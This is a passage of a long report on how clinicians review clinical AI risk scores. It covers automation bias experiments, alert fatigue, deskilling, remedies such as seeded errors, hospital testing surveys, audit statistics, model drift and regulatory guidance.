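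The largest experiment on monitoring itself comes from Ohio State University. The researchers describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The participants, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, each reviewed ten past intensive care cases as if watching the patients remotely. They always saw vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw a predicted chance of an emergency, notes highlighting the relevant data, both, or neither. They then rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10.

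With the most accurate predictions, participants did 53% to 67% better than they did alone, and with the most misleading ones they did 96% to 120% worse. Performance could fall by more than 100% because the researchers measured the gap between how concerned participants were about emergencies and about other patients. For example, if participants working without AI rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a 100% fall would close the 3-point gap. A 120% fall would mean they rated other patients 0.6 points higher than emergencies.

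The notes made little difference once a prediction was on the screen, even when the data they highlighted contradicted it. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) quotes Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, as saying that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Participants often misjudged cases that nurses working alone found easy, which weakens the hope that a nurse and a program will cover each other's weaknesses.

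These figures are for the most misleading predictions, and ordinary errors would probably do less damage. Most participants were undergraduates. The researchers say experience doesn't reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show that for this task.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 mammogram experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which experience did help. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, which is better but would still be alarmingly low for a safety check.

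### Language models, and a simulated sepsis ward

Language models can produce fluent arguments for their answers, which might help a reviewer find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the physicians had taken a course in using AI, and they were free to ignore the model. Those who received some deliberately wrong recommendations scored about 73% on written cases, compared with about 85% for those whose recommendations had no planted errors. Training did not fully protect the physicians from the errors, though the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

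Some explanations do seem to help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and also more accurate than those who saw only the model's diagnosis. A radiologist can compare each step with the image, which is hard to do with a heatmap. But average accuracy mostly reflects cases where the model was right, so the result is weaker evidence that radiologists would notice when the reasoning was wrong.

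Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested risk predictions that came with explanations on 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians. The clinicians could follow a patient's risk over time and see which results had affected it. They became more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Senior clinicians explored the underlying data more actively and used it to challenge the prediction, while juniors tended to use the program to organise their own analysis. The accuracy result is uncertain because there were so few participants, but a hospital should be wary of judging such a tool by how confident its staff feel.

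*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a simulation of sepsis treatment in which intensive care doctors examined a mannequin and reviewed the data for six patients. An experimenter playing the nurse asked each doctor how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give over the next hour. The doctor then saw an AI recommendation, safe or unsafe, with an explanation, and could change the prescription. The doctors looked at unsafe recommendations for longer than safe ones, but paid no more attention to their explanations. They seem to have noticed that something was odd without using the explanation to find out what. A mistaken "low risk" rating would probably be harder to notice than an odd dose, because doctors expect to see that rating for most patients.

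### Ignoring software that is right

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of failing to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model for a set of written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using their usual resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Those with access may have benefited less partly because of how they phrased their questions, since the researchers wrote careful instructions when testing the model alone. Still, many of the physicians had access to a better answer and did not use it.

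Ward staff often have a simpler reason to ignore correct output. They have seen too many false alarms. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues gave students a computer task and interrupted it with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most students responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were genuine. In the test on past records, about 9% of eCARTv5's moderate alerts were correct. If nurses responded to these alerts at that rate, they would ignore about nine in ten of the correct ones too.

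Nurses are unlikely to behave so mechanically, but studies of working clinicians have found a similar pattern. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Jessica Ancker and colleagues followed 112 primary care clinicians and reported in 2017 that each additional reminder in a visit made them about 30% less likely to accept one. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance. Neither study shows how many of the ignored alerts would have helped anyone. When doctors have a good reason to ignore an alert, it is often that they have already dealt with the problem.

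This is called alert fatigue. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of AI in nursing, reports that accurate tools brought no benefit when they disrupted work or added to alert fatigue. Alert fatigue may partly explain why staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts, but the model was also inaccurate, and the staff may have been right to distrust it.

Training is difficult because reducing one error may increase the other. Nurses whose hospital warns them about automation bias may accept fewer wrong labels but also answer fewer correct alerts. The hospital therefore has to measure both errors, preferably in the same staff.

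### Losing practice

There is now some evidence from colonoscopy to support Gitau's worry that doctors will lose the skills they need to check software. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that began using AI to help find polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The software marks suspicious areas on the live video. After the centres introduced it, doctors used it in some examinations but not others.

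The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, the kind of polyp that most often becomes cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so they had already learned to look for polyps themselves.

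That would be a remarkably fast loss of skill, and because the study was observational, there are other possible explanations. The patients in the two periods may have differed. The doctors may also have been busier in the second period, when the study included 1,382 examinations, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a lower rate than before they had the software. Loss of skill doesn't easily explain that, since the software should have made up for it, so some of the fall probably came from the patients or the workload. A better study would randomly assign doctors to months with or without AI and then test all of them on the same recordings.

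The result applies only partly to monitoring. Finding a polyp depends on a doctor's continuous visual attention, and a marker on the screen may quickly change where the doctor looks. A ward nurse still talks to patients and takes their vital signs even when software computes a score. Software that cancels those visits is a greater danger, because a nurse who rarely sees the patients labelled low risk gets less practice at telling a stable patient from one who is just beginning to deteriorate, a skill she would need to check the labels. No study has yet measured whether this happens.

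### Why low-risk labels are harder to check

In these experiments, the software was wrong much more often than a useful low-risk label would be. Half of the AI-assisted cases in the 2023 *JAMA* study used predictions from a biased model, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammogram study were wrong. By comparison, 10 of the 865 low-risk labels were wrong in the invented ward of 1,000 patients.

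People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Karla Evans and colleagues found a similar effect among radiologists in 2013. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in mammograms that the researchers slipped into the ordinary work of a screening programme, where cancer is rare. They missed 12% when they read the same images in a set where half showed cancer.

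Good reviewing also feels like a waste of time when errors are rare. Suppose a doctor catches half of the 10 wrong labels and wrongly rejects 5% of the 855 correct ones. Her overrides keep 5 patients under observation who need it and about 43 who do not. Her colleagues will see that about nine in ten of her overrides were unnecessary, and the bed manager will probably raise this with her. If she starts accepting more labels, it will be some time before anyone notices a difference.

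Nobody goes to the bedside in response to a low-risk label, either, and a doctor who checks the label from a desk has only the data that the software used. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. Nobody can confirm at 10 p.m. that a patient will still be well at 6 a.m., whereas a doctor can check a fracture on an X-ray in a few seconds.

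### Remedies and how well they worked

The most obvious remedy is to have reviewers judge first, because the software cannot influence an answer they have already given. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a second opinion. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had 199 people without medical training choose ingredients for healthier meals. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the AI when they had to decide first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it than when it came with an ordinary explanation, but they disliked the designs that helped most.

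Another approach is to show when the software is unsure. In a 2020 experiment on guessing people's incomes, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that showing a model's confidence helped people know when to trust it but did not make their final decisions more accurate. Jabbour and colleagues instead hid the model's doubtful ratings and displayed a message saying that the model deferred to the clinician. They used the known diagnoses to find every wrong rating, which gave this approach an unrealistic advantage, though about 11% of the hidden ratings were correct.

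| Treatment decisions | Clinician alone | Wrong ratings shown | Ratings hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left untreated despite need | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the ratings eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatments but did not reduce the increase in missed treatments. When the model showed no rating for a condition, clinicians may have assumed that the patient did not have it, although they had ticked a box confirming that a missing rating did not mean this. Alternatively, the ratings still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other diagnoses. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only 2 among those who had, but the second group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

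This matters for the suggestion that software should handle clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a doctor. A doctor at Joan Pritchard's hospital might see "no label" beside her name and take it as mild reassurance. The hospital would probably have to use the message to request something specific, such as a visit before discharge, and it would have to test whether doctors made the visit.

Seeding known errors means giving reviewers some wrong outputs to see whether they catch them. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. In a 2008 laboratory experiment with 24 people running a simulated industrial plant, Elin Bahner and colleagues found that participants who had experienced automation failures during training later checked the automation's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

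A hospital could test how often doctors catch wrong labels by adding the records of past patients who deteriorated to their review list, each labelled low-risk, and removing them before anyone acted on them. If doctors caught 15 of 30, the true catch rate would be between about 31% and 69%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is much better than assuming doctors catch everything, an assumption Green criticises in government. The added records might also keep reviewers alert. Adding 90 to the 865 labels would raise the share of wrong ones from about 1% to 10%, and over that range Wolfe's volunteers went from missing 30% to missing 16%. Nobody has shown that this works for monitoring decisions, and doctors may resent spending a tenth of their reviewing time on patients who left months ago.

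| Remedy | Tested on | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Written cases, images and monitoring data | Little or no protection from wrong output in the 2023 *JAMA* and Ohio State experiments, but better accuracy with step-by-step reasoning in radiology |
| Judging first | Animal X-rays and meal choices | Less agreement with wrong output, and with correct output on the X-rays |
| Showing confidence | Income guesses | Better-placed trust, no gain in accuracy |
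| Hiding doubtful output | Written cases of respiratory failure | Fewer unnecessary treatments, but missed treatments stayed high |
| Failures during training | A simulated industrial plant | More checking |
| Independent information | Chest X-rays | Better diagnoses |

The last remedy is to give the reviewer information that the software did not have. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not help on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own opinion. They also treated agreement with the AI as independent evidence, even though both opinions came from the same image.

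Of these remedies, only explanations have been tested on anything close to a monitoring decision. Independent information would be the easiest of the others to try on a ward. A hospital could randomly assign each low-risk label to be checked either by a doctor who reads the chart or by a nurse who, before seeing the label, asks the patient how they feel, takes new vital signs and writes down whether she is worried. The nurse's check would take perhaps five minutes longer, but only that check could have picked up what Joan said in the night.

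## How hospitals review these systems in practice

In an experiment, researchers can plant errors and count how many a reviewer catches. Few people seem to have tried this on working wards, so most of the evidence about everyday review comes from surveys and interviews, which can be hard to interpret. For example, a manager who says the hospital monitors its software may mean a monthly report or a single look at the figures after launch.

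### Whether anyone tests the software

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published the best-known figures in *Health Affairs* in 2025, from a 2023 survey of American hospitals. They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those had models from their electronic records vendor, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% for bias, such as worse performance for some groups of patients. Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to run such tests, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Poorer hospitals therefore probably depend most on the vendor's figures, which greatly overstated how well Epic's sepsis model worked at Michigan.

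ONC, the federal office for health information technology, funds the survey and has published results for 2024 as well. By then 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records. Those hospitals reported the following:

| Check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Only some or a few models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 17% |
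| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 20% |

Nong's 61% and 44% are close to the 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so Nong probably didn't count hospitals that tested only a few. Either way, testing seems to be getting more common.

The figures may still be too favourable. Only about half of the hospitals replied, typically through their chief information officer, who has some reason to report that things are in order. Hospitals also use predictive AI for billing and scheduling, so one that tested "some" of its models might have tested a model that predicts missed appointments but not one that scores ward patients. In 2024, 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and nearly all the rest answered yes. Similarly, 18% didn't know whether anyone monitored the models after launch, and nearly all the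 rest answered yes.

Hospitals also have more software to check each year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that in the 2025 round of the survey, 70% of all hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks and 39% used it to monitor health. Hospitals that used AI applied it to nine different tasks on average. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) suggests that hospitals used AI less for monitoring health in 2024 because clinicians doubted its accuracy and reliability. If so, some hospitals are being careful before they install software, which a survey of testing would not measure.

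*New Healthcare AI "Operational Control-Plane" Benchmark Finds Governance Readiness Lagging* (Black Book Research, 2026) gives a much worse result than the federal survey, with 75% of respondents reporting no routine monitoring of performance or drift after launch. It is a press release from a market research company and an AI advisory firm, so it deserves less weight. But the two results may conflict less than they appear to, since a hospital that evaluated a model once after launch could tell ONC that it had evaluated the model and still tell Black Book that it had no routine monitoring.

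Health system leaders don't agree on what testing AI tools involves. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes a report based on interviews with 27 of them in May and June 2026. Among organisations that had bought AI tools from outside companies, 92% said they evaluated them, but only 44% of leaders had a dedicated place to do it. Some used "validation" to mean checking that a tool fitted into the working day, a check that a model could easily pass while mislabelling one in three deteriorating patients. Others meant tracking accuracy, bias and drift over time.

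Published accounts of rollouts rarely describe what clinicians do after launch. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. None reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the software, although nearly all had involved doctors in developing and testing it. Yesil does not name the review, and his title overstates the finding, because researchers often write up a project soon after it starts and may leave out a committee that meets every quarter. Some clinicians do stay involved, such as Kaiser's remote nurses, who screen each alert. Still, if twelve teams described their training data but not continuing oversight, they probably gave the oversight less thought.

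### Who can overrule it

Each hospital makes its own rules about who may override software. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, 40% of nurses whose hospitals used software to predict outcomes, complications or discharge needs said they could not change the scores to reflect their judgement. Advisory Board (2024) also reports that 60% of nurses did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when bringing in AI. The union campaigns against the way hospitals use AI, and nurses with complaints were probably more likely to answer.

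It is less serious for nurses to be unable to change a score than to be unable to act against it. If they could edit the score, the hospital would lose its record of what the software calculated. Nurses mainly need to be able to call a doctor about a patient with a low score, and to leave a patient alone when a high score is plainly wrong.

Overriding an alert can be difficult for nurses. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse and union representative at UC Davis Medical Center in California. A sepsis alert required her to take blood from a leukaemia patient, though she was fairly sure the patient did not have sepsis. She needed a doctor's approval to override the alert, and she said she could face disciplinary action if she was wrong. She took the blood, and the patient turned out not to have sepsis.

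The hospital had some reason for its rule, since sepsis can kill within hours and a blood test to catch it is a small burden. But the rule gives nurses an incentive to comply even when they are confident an alert is wrong, because they can cite the protocol if they follow a wrong alert but only their own judgement if they wrongly override one. One case can't show how often hospitals punish anyone, and no national survey appears to have counted how many require a physician's approval.

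A nurse who distrusts a low-risk label can usually take another set of vital signs without asking anyone, as many staff did in the UCSF night trial. But she can't order heart monitoring or keep a patient in hospital, so doing either would take a physician's order and perhaps an argument with whoever manages the beds. A hospital that wants nurses to act on their doubts could let any nurse restore the previous level of monitoring at once and have a physician review it in the morning. Most of the restored monitoring will turn out to be unnecessary, so the hospital would also have to promise not to discipline anyone for it.

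### What nurses say

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) begins with a night shift worked by Susan, a fictional nurse based on the combined experiences of real nurses. She works with at least eight kinds of AI during the shift. While she is checking a patient in one room, a remote nurse, whose name she never learns, tells her to go to another patient who is at risk of falling. Later she corrects AI-written summaries and orders.

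The interruption shows how an alert can draw attention away from another patient. When the remote nurse sends Susan down the corridor, the patient she was checking gets less of her time. A study can detect any harm to him only if, like Kaiser's, it also follows patients without alerts.

Wells and Park drew up a list of AI tools from focus groups with nurses and from industry and news sources, then refined it with workshop feedback. They also examined three products in depth, including one that monitors patients. Their publisher, the AI Now Institute, is a research and advocacy organisation that opposes the concentration of power in AI companies, and they describe AI firms as making an "experimental push" into patient care. Focus groups can uncover problems that a questionnaire might miss, but neither they nor a composite character can show how common those problems are. There is some support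 elsewhere for one of the report's central complaints, that nurses often get no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

A March 2026 survey asked 355 doctors and nurses about generative AI, which writes text. According to TechTarget's *Survey*, 21% of doctors and 36% of nurses knew of a policy their organisation had published on authorised uses. Of those who did, 22%, or about 6% of everyone surveyed, knew of one that set out the responsibilities of clinicians and of the tools. Hospitals may have clearer rules for risk scores, which they have used for longer.

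Some complaints concern information that nurses used to tell each other. ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools* quotes a nurse named Breslin, whose hospital used an automated report to replace the conversation about each patient arriving from the emergency department. He once walked into a room without a mask because the report hadn't alerted him that the patient had COVID. Another report left out that a patient had a weakened immune system, while Breslin was also looking after people with COVID and flu. He could have asked about these things in the old conversation. A report could just as easily leave out a remark like Joan Pritchard's, that she felt "not right".

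The American Nurses Association is less hostile to AI than the union. Its 2022 position statement treats AI as an addition to a nurse's knowledge and skill, not a replacement for them. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of its parent organisation, the American Nurses Enterprise, told Hagland that companies were giving nurses clinical tools built without their input, some of which didn't solve any problem the nurses had (*Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, 2026). He wants hospitals to involve both a triage nurse and a nurse who specialises in computer systems whenever they redesign triage.

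Goettl finds sepsis alerts exciting. A patient's pulse might go from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours, and the usual alarm sounds only at 125. Software could detect the rise earlier and connect it with a single episode of vomiting, a borderline fever and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

National Nurses United opposes AI more strongly than many other unions, which ask for a say in how employers introduce it, but even it accepts that AI could help its members, according to Tech Policy Press. In a survey of more than 500 American nurses by the consultancy McKinsey, respondents expressed strong belief in AI's potential, and nearly 65% were using more AI tools than a year earlier. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so its results may lean in favor of AI, the opposite direction from the union's. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing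 with AI* also reports that this belief has not led to widespread use.

Hospitals usually reply that clinicians remain in charge. When nurses protested outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco in April 2024, the company said that its AI tools do not make medical decisions. In its alert system, a physician does decide on the treatment. But the company's statement doesn't answer Beebe's complaint about a different hospital, because a protocol can require a nurse to act on an alert even if the software makes no decisions.

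### What patients want

A 2023 Pew Research Center poll, cited in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, found that 60% of Americans would be uncomfortable if their clinicians relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment. More recent polling suggests that more adults are open to AI in health care if a human does the final review, according to Luther's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*.

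People who give that answer probably imagine a doctor thinking about their case. They might feel differently about a doctor who accepts every label, or a nurse who may override the software but fears discipline if she does. A hospital that tells patients "a clinician reviews every decision" should therefore know how long the review takes and how often it changes the decision. Pew asked about diagnosis and treatment. People may care less about who decides to let them sleep through the night, and would probably care more about who decides to send them home.

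### Running the software in the background

Hospitals can catch many errors by testing a tool before staff see its scores. Paul Testa, the informatics chief at NYU Langone Health in New York, said in TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support* that his team runs a new tool in the background for months. Then a small group of physicians gets the alerts in real time and judges whether they are accurate, timely and relevant. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 consensus statement, recommends the same kind of silent testing for high-risk tools, with shorter trials for lower-risk ones.

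A silent test can reveal blood results that arrive too late to be useful, a ward that records oxygen in an unusual way, or a threshold that would trigger sixty pages a night to the response team. It also lets the hospital count the software's misses before reducing anyone's monitoring, as the sponsor of Drug A could. But it may underestimate the harm of reduced monitoring because patients still receive their usual care during the test. Asthma similarly looked safe in the pneumonia records because patients with asthma had received more intensive care.

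### Reviewing some labels instead of all of them

The experiments on clinicians give little reason to expect that a hospital would catch most misses by having someone check every label once the software is live. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, also warns against relying on human oversight that is only nominal.

The alternative is to review exceptions. A nurse might see only patients whose score is close to the threshold, whose last vital signs are many hours old, who lack a blood test the model relies on, or whom another nurse has marked as worrying. Suppose a hospital issues 10,000 low-risk labels a year and 50 of them (0.5%) are misses. If 1,500 labels meet at least one of these conditions, and those include 30 of the misses, the nurse finds one miss in every 50 patients she reviews, compared with one in 200 across all low-risk labels. That is about four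 patients a day, few enough for her to visit each at the bedside.

The other 20 misses take effect without anyone reviewing them. A hospital can reduce that number by adding conditions, but each one adds patients to the nurse's list. If the hospital adds enough conditions, she will be approving labels at a desk again.

### An audit that finds something

The same hospital might decide to check decisions afterwards. The obvious method is to pick charts at random. If auditors read 200 of the 10,000, they can expect to find one miss, because 0.5% of 200 is 1. The chance that they find none at all is

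(1 − 0.005)^200 = 0.367,

or about 37%. More than a third of the time, the committee would hear that auditors had read 200 charts and found no errors, while about 50 patients a year were deteriorating with a low-risk label. To have a 95% chance of finding even one miss, the auditors would have to read about 600 charts.

Starting with the patients who came to harm is much more efficient. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 labelled patients died, had an emergency transfer to intensive care or came back to hospital within a month. Most of these events, such as a readmission after a fall at home three weeks later, had nothing to do with the label. But 40 of the 50 misses ended in one of these events. The other 10 patients deteriorated but recovered on the ward.

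| Audit | Charts read | Misses found, on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 charts at random | 200 | 1 | 37% |
| 600 charts at random | 600 | 3 | 5% |
| Every death, emergency transfer and readmission | 300 | 40 | Practically zero |

This kind of audit can also show when the software is getting worse. The hospital would normally find about 10 misses a quarter. If it investigated whenever it found 16 or more, it would raise a false alarm in about 5% of quarters and notice a doubling of the miss rate within one quarter about 84% of the time. If it instead reviewed 200 random charts a year and investigated whenever two or more were misses, it would raise a false alarm in about one year in four and overlook a doubling about 40% of the time. Even with the first audit, a doubling would mean 12 or 13 extra misses in the quarter before anyone noticed.

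Checking the bad outcomes also has limits. Auditors who know that a patient died may see warning signs that nobody could reasonably have acted on. The hospital may never hear about patients who die at home or go to another hospital, so someone has to look for them. The method also leaves out the 10 patients who recovered. A hospital could learn about such patients by continuing its usual checks on a small random sample of patients labelled low risk.

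Auditors should also count overrides. A physician who has accepted every label in 2,000 cases is probably not reading them, and if one ward restores monitoring far more often than the others, its nurses may have noticed a problem. Hospitals often lack the records for this. In the Black Book survey, 84% of respondents said their organisations didn't capture overrides consistently, and 76% reported gaps that would keep them from reconstructing how the software's output led to a decision. The survey is a weak source, but staff often override software by doing something else, and plausibly nobody writes this down.

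### Committees and the off switch

ONC found that three-quarters of hospitals with predictive AI made more than one person or group accountable for evaluating it. A special committee or task force was accountable at 66% of these hospitals, department leaders at 60%, a committee on decision support at 56%, a senior executive at 55% and the IT staff at 41%. ONC compares this favourably with banks, which use several lines of defence against faulty models.

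Each group may also assume that another is checking. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where laws exist but nobody has been clearly assigned to monitor and correct clinical AI, or nobody does it. A committee can avoid some of this by keeping a list of every model in use, with its current version, last review date and the name of one person responsible for it. In the Black Book survey, 88% of respondents said their list was missing or incomplete.

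The committee also needs the power to turn the software off. In April 2020, the committee that governs clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated Epic's sepsis model because COVID had changed the hospital's patients and the model was producing spurious alerts. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021.

Turning off a low-risk label is harder, because staff have to resume the checks it replaced. Suppose a hospital lets 250 patients sleep each night who would otherwise have had two five-minute checks. Resuming those checks would immediately add more than 40 hours of work a night. If the hospital has already cut its night staff because of the software, the committee has little practical ability to switch it off, despite having the authority. A hospital should therefore find out in advance how quickly it could restore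 the old schedule, perhaps by restoring it for a week.

### Drift, and a system for managing updates

The COVID example is an extreme case of drift, which is usually harder to notice. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists new coding habits, different laboratory equipment, a changing population and new ways of treating patients as causes. If a laboratory replaces its analysers, for instance, it might report slightly lower values for the same blood, and a model could then start to underestimate the risk of everyone who has the test.

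Drift comes in two main kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a hospital opens a geriatric ward and the average age of its patients rises. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, so patients with the same readings as before now face a different risk. Covariate shift is easier to detect because a hospital can compare this month's inputs with last year's without waiting to see which patients deteriorate.

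Neither kind is likely to show up in reports to regulators. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 943 reports about 823 AI devices in the FDA's database of adverse events. The analysis concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe, and noted that drift itself does not count as an adverse event. A report requires an incident, and a model that goes from catching 80% of deteriorating patients to 70% may never produce one that anybody connects with the software.

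Afdideh and colleagues, most of them at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, designed AEGIS to apply fixed rules whenever a developer retrains a model on new data. Most medical AI doesn't keep learning by itself. Farhad Abtahi, one of the researchers, told Newsbeast that most devices are "locked" after approval and that every improvement requires retraining and validation. AEGIS checks each new version in this order:

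1. If the new version falls below an absolute safety limit, AEGIS rejects it. In the sepsis example, the limit was a sensitivity of 65%.
2. If it is noticeably worse than a fixed reference, or only just above the safety limit, AEGIS refers it to clinicians for review.
3. If it performs well enough but the incoming data have shifted moderately, AEGIS approves it with conditions.
4. Otherwise AEGIS approves it.

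A separate alarm covers the version already in use. This is sensible because the old version may be failing when the new one is unsafe. Rejecting the update would then leave patients with a bad model, and someone would have to decide whether to turn it off.

The researchers tried AEGIS on a model that predicts sepsis. The first version had a sensitivity of 72.3%, and AEGIS approved five updates trained on more data from the same hospital. Data from a second hospital led to a conditional approval. After the researchers contaminated the training data, sensitivity fell to 70.2%, and AEGIS referred that version to clinicians because it was 2.1 percentage points below the reference. When they corrupted a large batch of data, sensitivity fell to 42.8%, and AEGIS rejected the new version and issued an alarm about the old one. AEGIS approved the version after the referred one even though its sensitivity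 was slightly lower, at 69.7%, which seems inconsistent with a fixed reference.

These tests were designed to trigger each decision, so they show that the rules mostly work as intended, but not that AEGIS would catch an unexpected problem. The researchers also ran a more natural test, in which AEGIS compared 34 inputs to distinguish one hospital's patients from another's. With batches of at least 500 patients, it always detected the second hospital and never raised a false alarm about the first. It was less reliable with smaller batches, so a small hospital might wait months to collect enough patients.

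The researchers stress that the thresholds are only illustrations. A safety limit of 65% would allow a model to miss 35 of every 100 patients with sepsis, which might be tolerable if the model only adds an extra alert, but hardly if it labels patients as low-risk.

For reduced monitoring, a bigger weakness is that the drift score detects only changes in the inputs. Suppose a hospital starts checking low-risk patients every 12 hours instead of every 4. The model receives the same inputs as before for a patient with a pulse of 85 and a normal temperature, but that patient is now in more danger if something goes wrong overnight. This is concept drift, which Afdideh and colleagues leave for future work. The performance checks may also miss it, because AEGIS tests each new version on a fixed set of past patients, who would all have been checked every 4 hours. A hospital would still need to review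 its deaths and emergency transfers.

### Guidance from the accreditors

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI together with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospital systems and technology companies. The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, continuing quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The two organisations said they would follow it with playbooks and an optional certification for hospitals.

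The Joint Commission could have a lot of influence, because hospitals take its inspections seriously and many depend on its accreditation for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. If inspectors asked to see the latest audit of each risk score, hospitals would probably start auditing them. A voluntary certificate is more likely to attract hospitals that already do audits.

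CHAI's role has become less certain. It had planned to provide methods for evaluating health AI, developed jointly by technology firms and hospitals. The AI Now Institute writes that CHAI failed to produce independent benchmarks and changed its mission after three years, and that CHAI's priorities now include disclosing conflicts of interest and protecting intellectual property. AI Now criticizes industry self-regulation and may be judging CHAI harshly. Independent benchmarks would have most helped hospitals that cannot afford to test models themselves.

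The guidance also encourages hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially so that others can learn from them. This should work reasonably well for false alarms and wrong treatment suggestions, which staff can see. But a nurse who finds a patient collapsed at 6 a.m. may not know that software cancelled the 2 a.m. check, so the incident form would need a question about cancelled checks.

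## What the law requires, and who is liable

The Joint Commission's guidance is voluntary, but hospitals and their suppliers must also follow the law. The FDA regulates some monitoring software as a medical device, and the European Union's AI Act includes human oversight requirements. If a patient dies after software wrongly labelled them low-risk, a court may have to decide who is liable.

### When monitoring software is a medical device

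A company that wants to sell a medical device in the United States usually needs the FDA's permission, unless the device is very low-risk. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet to escape regulation as a device:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors, such as a heart tracing.
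2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as a single blood pressure reading.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. Its developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

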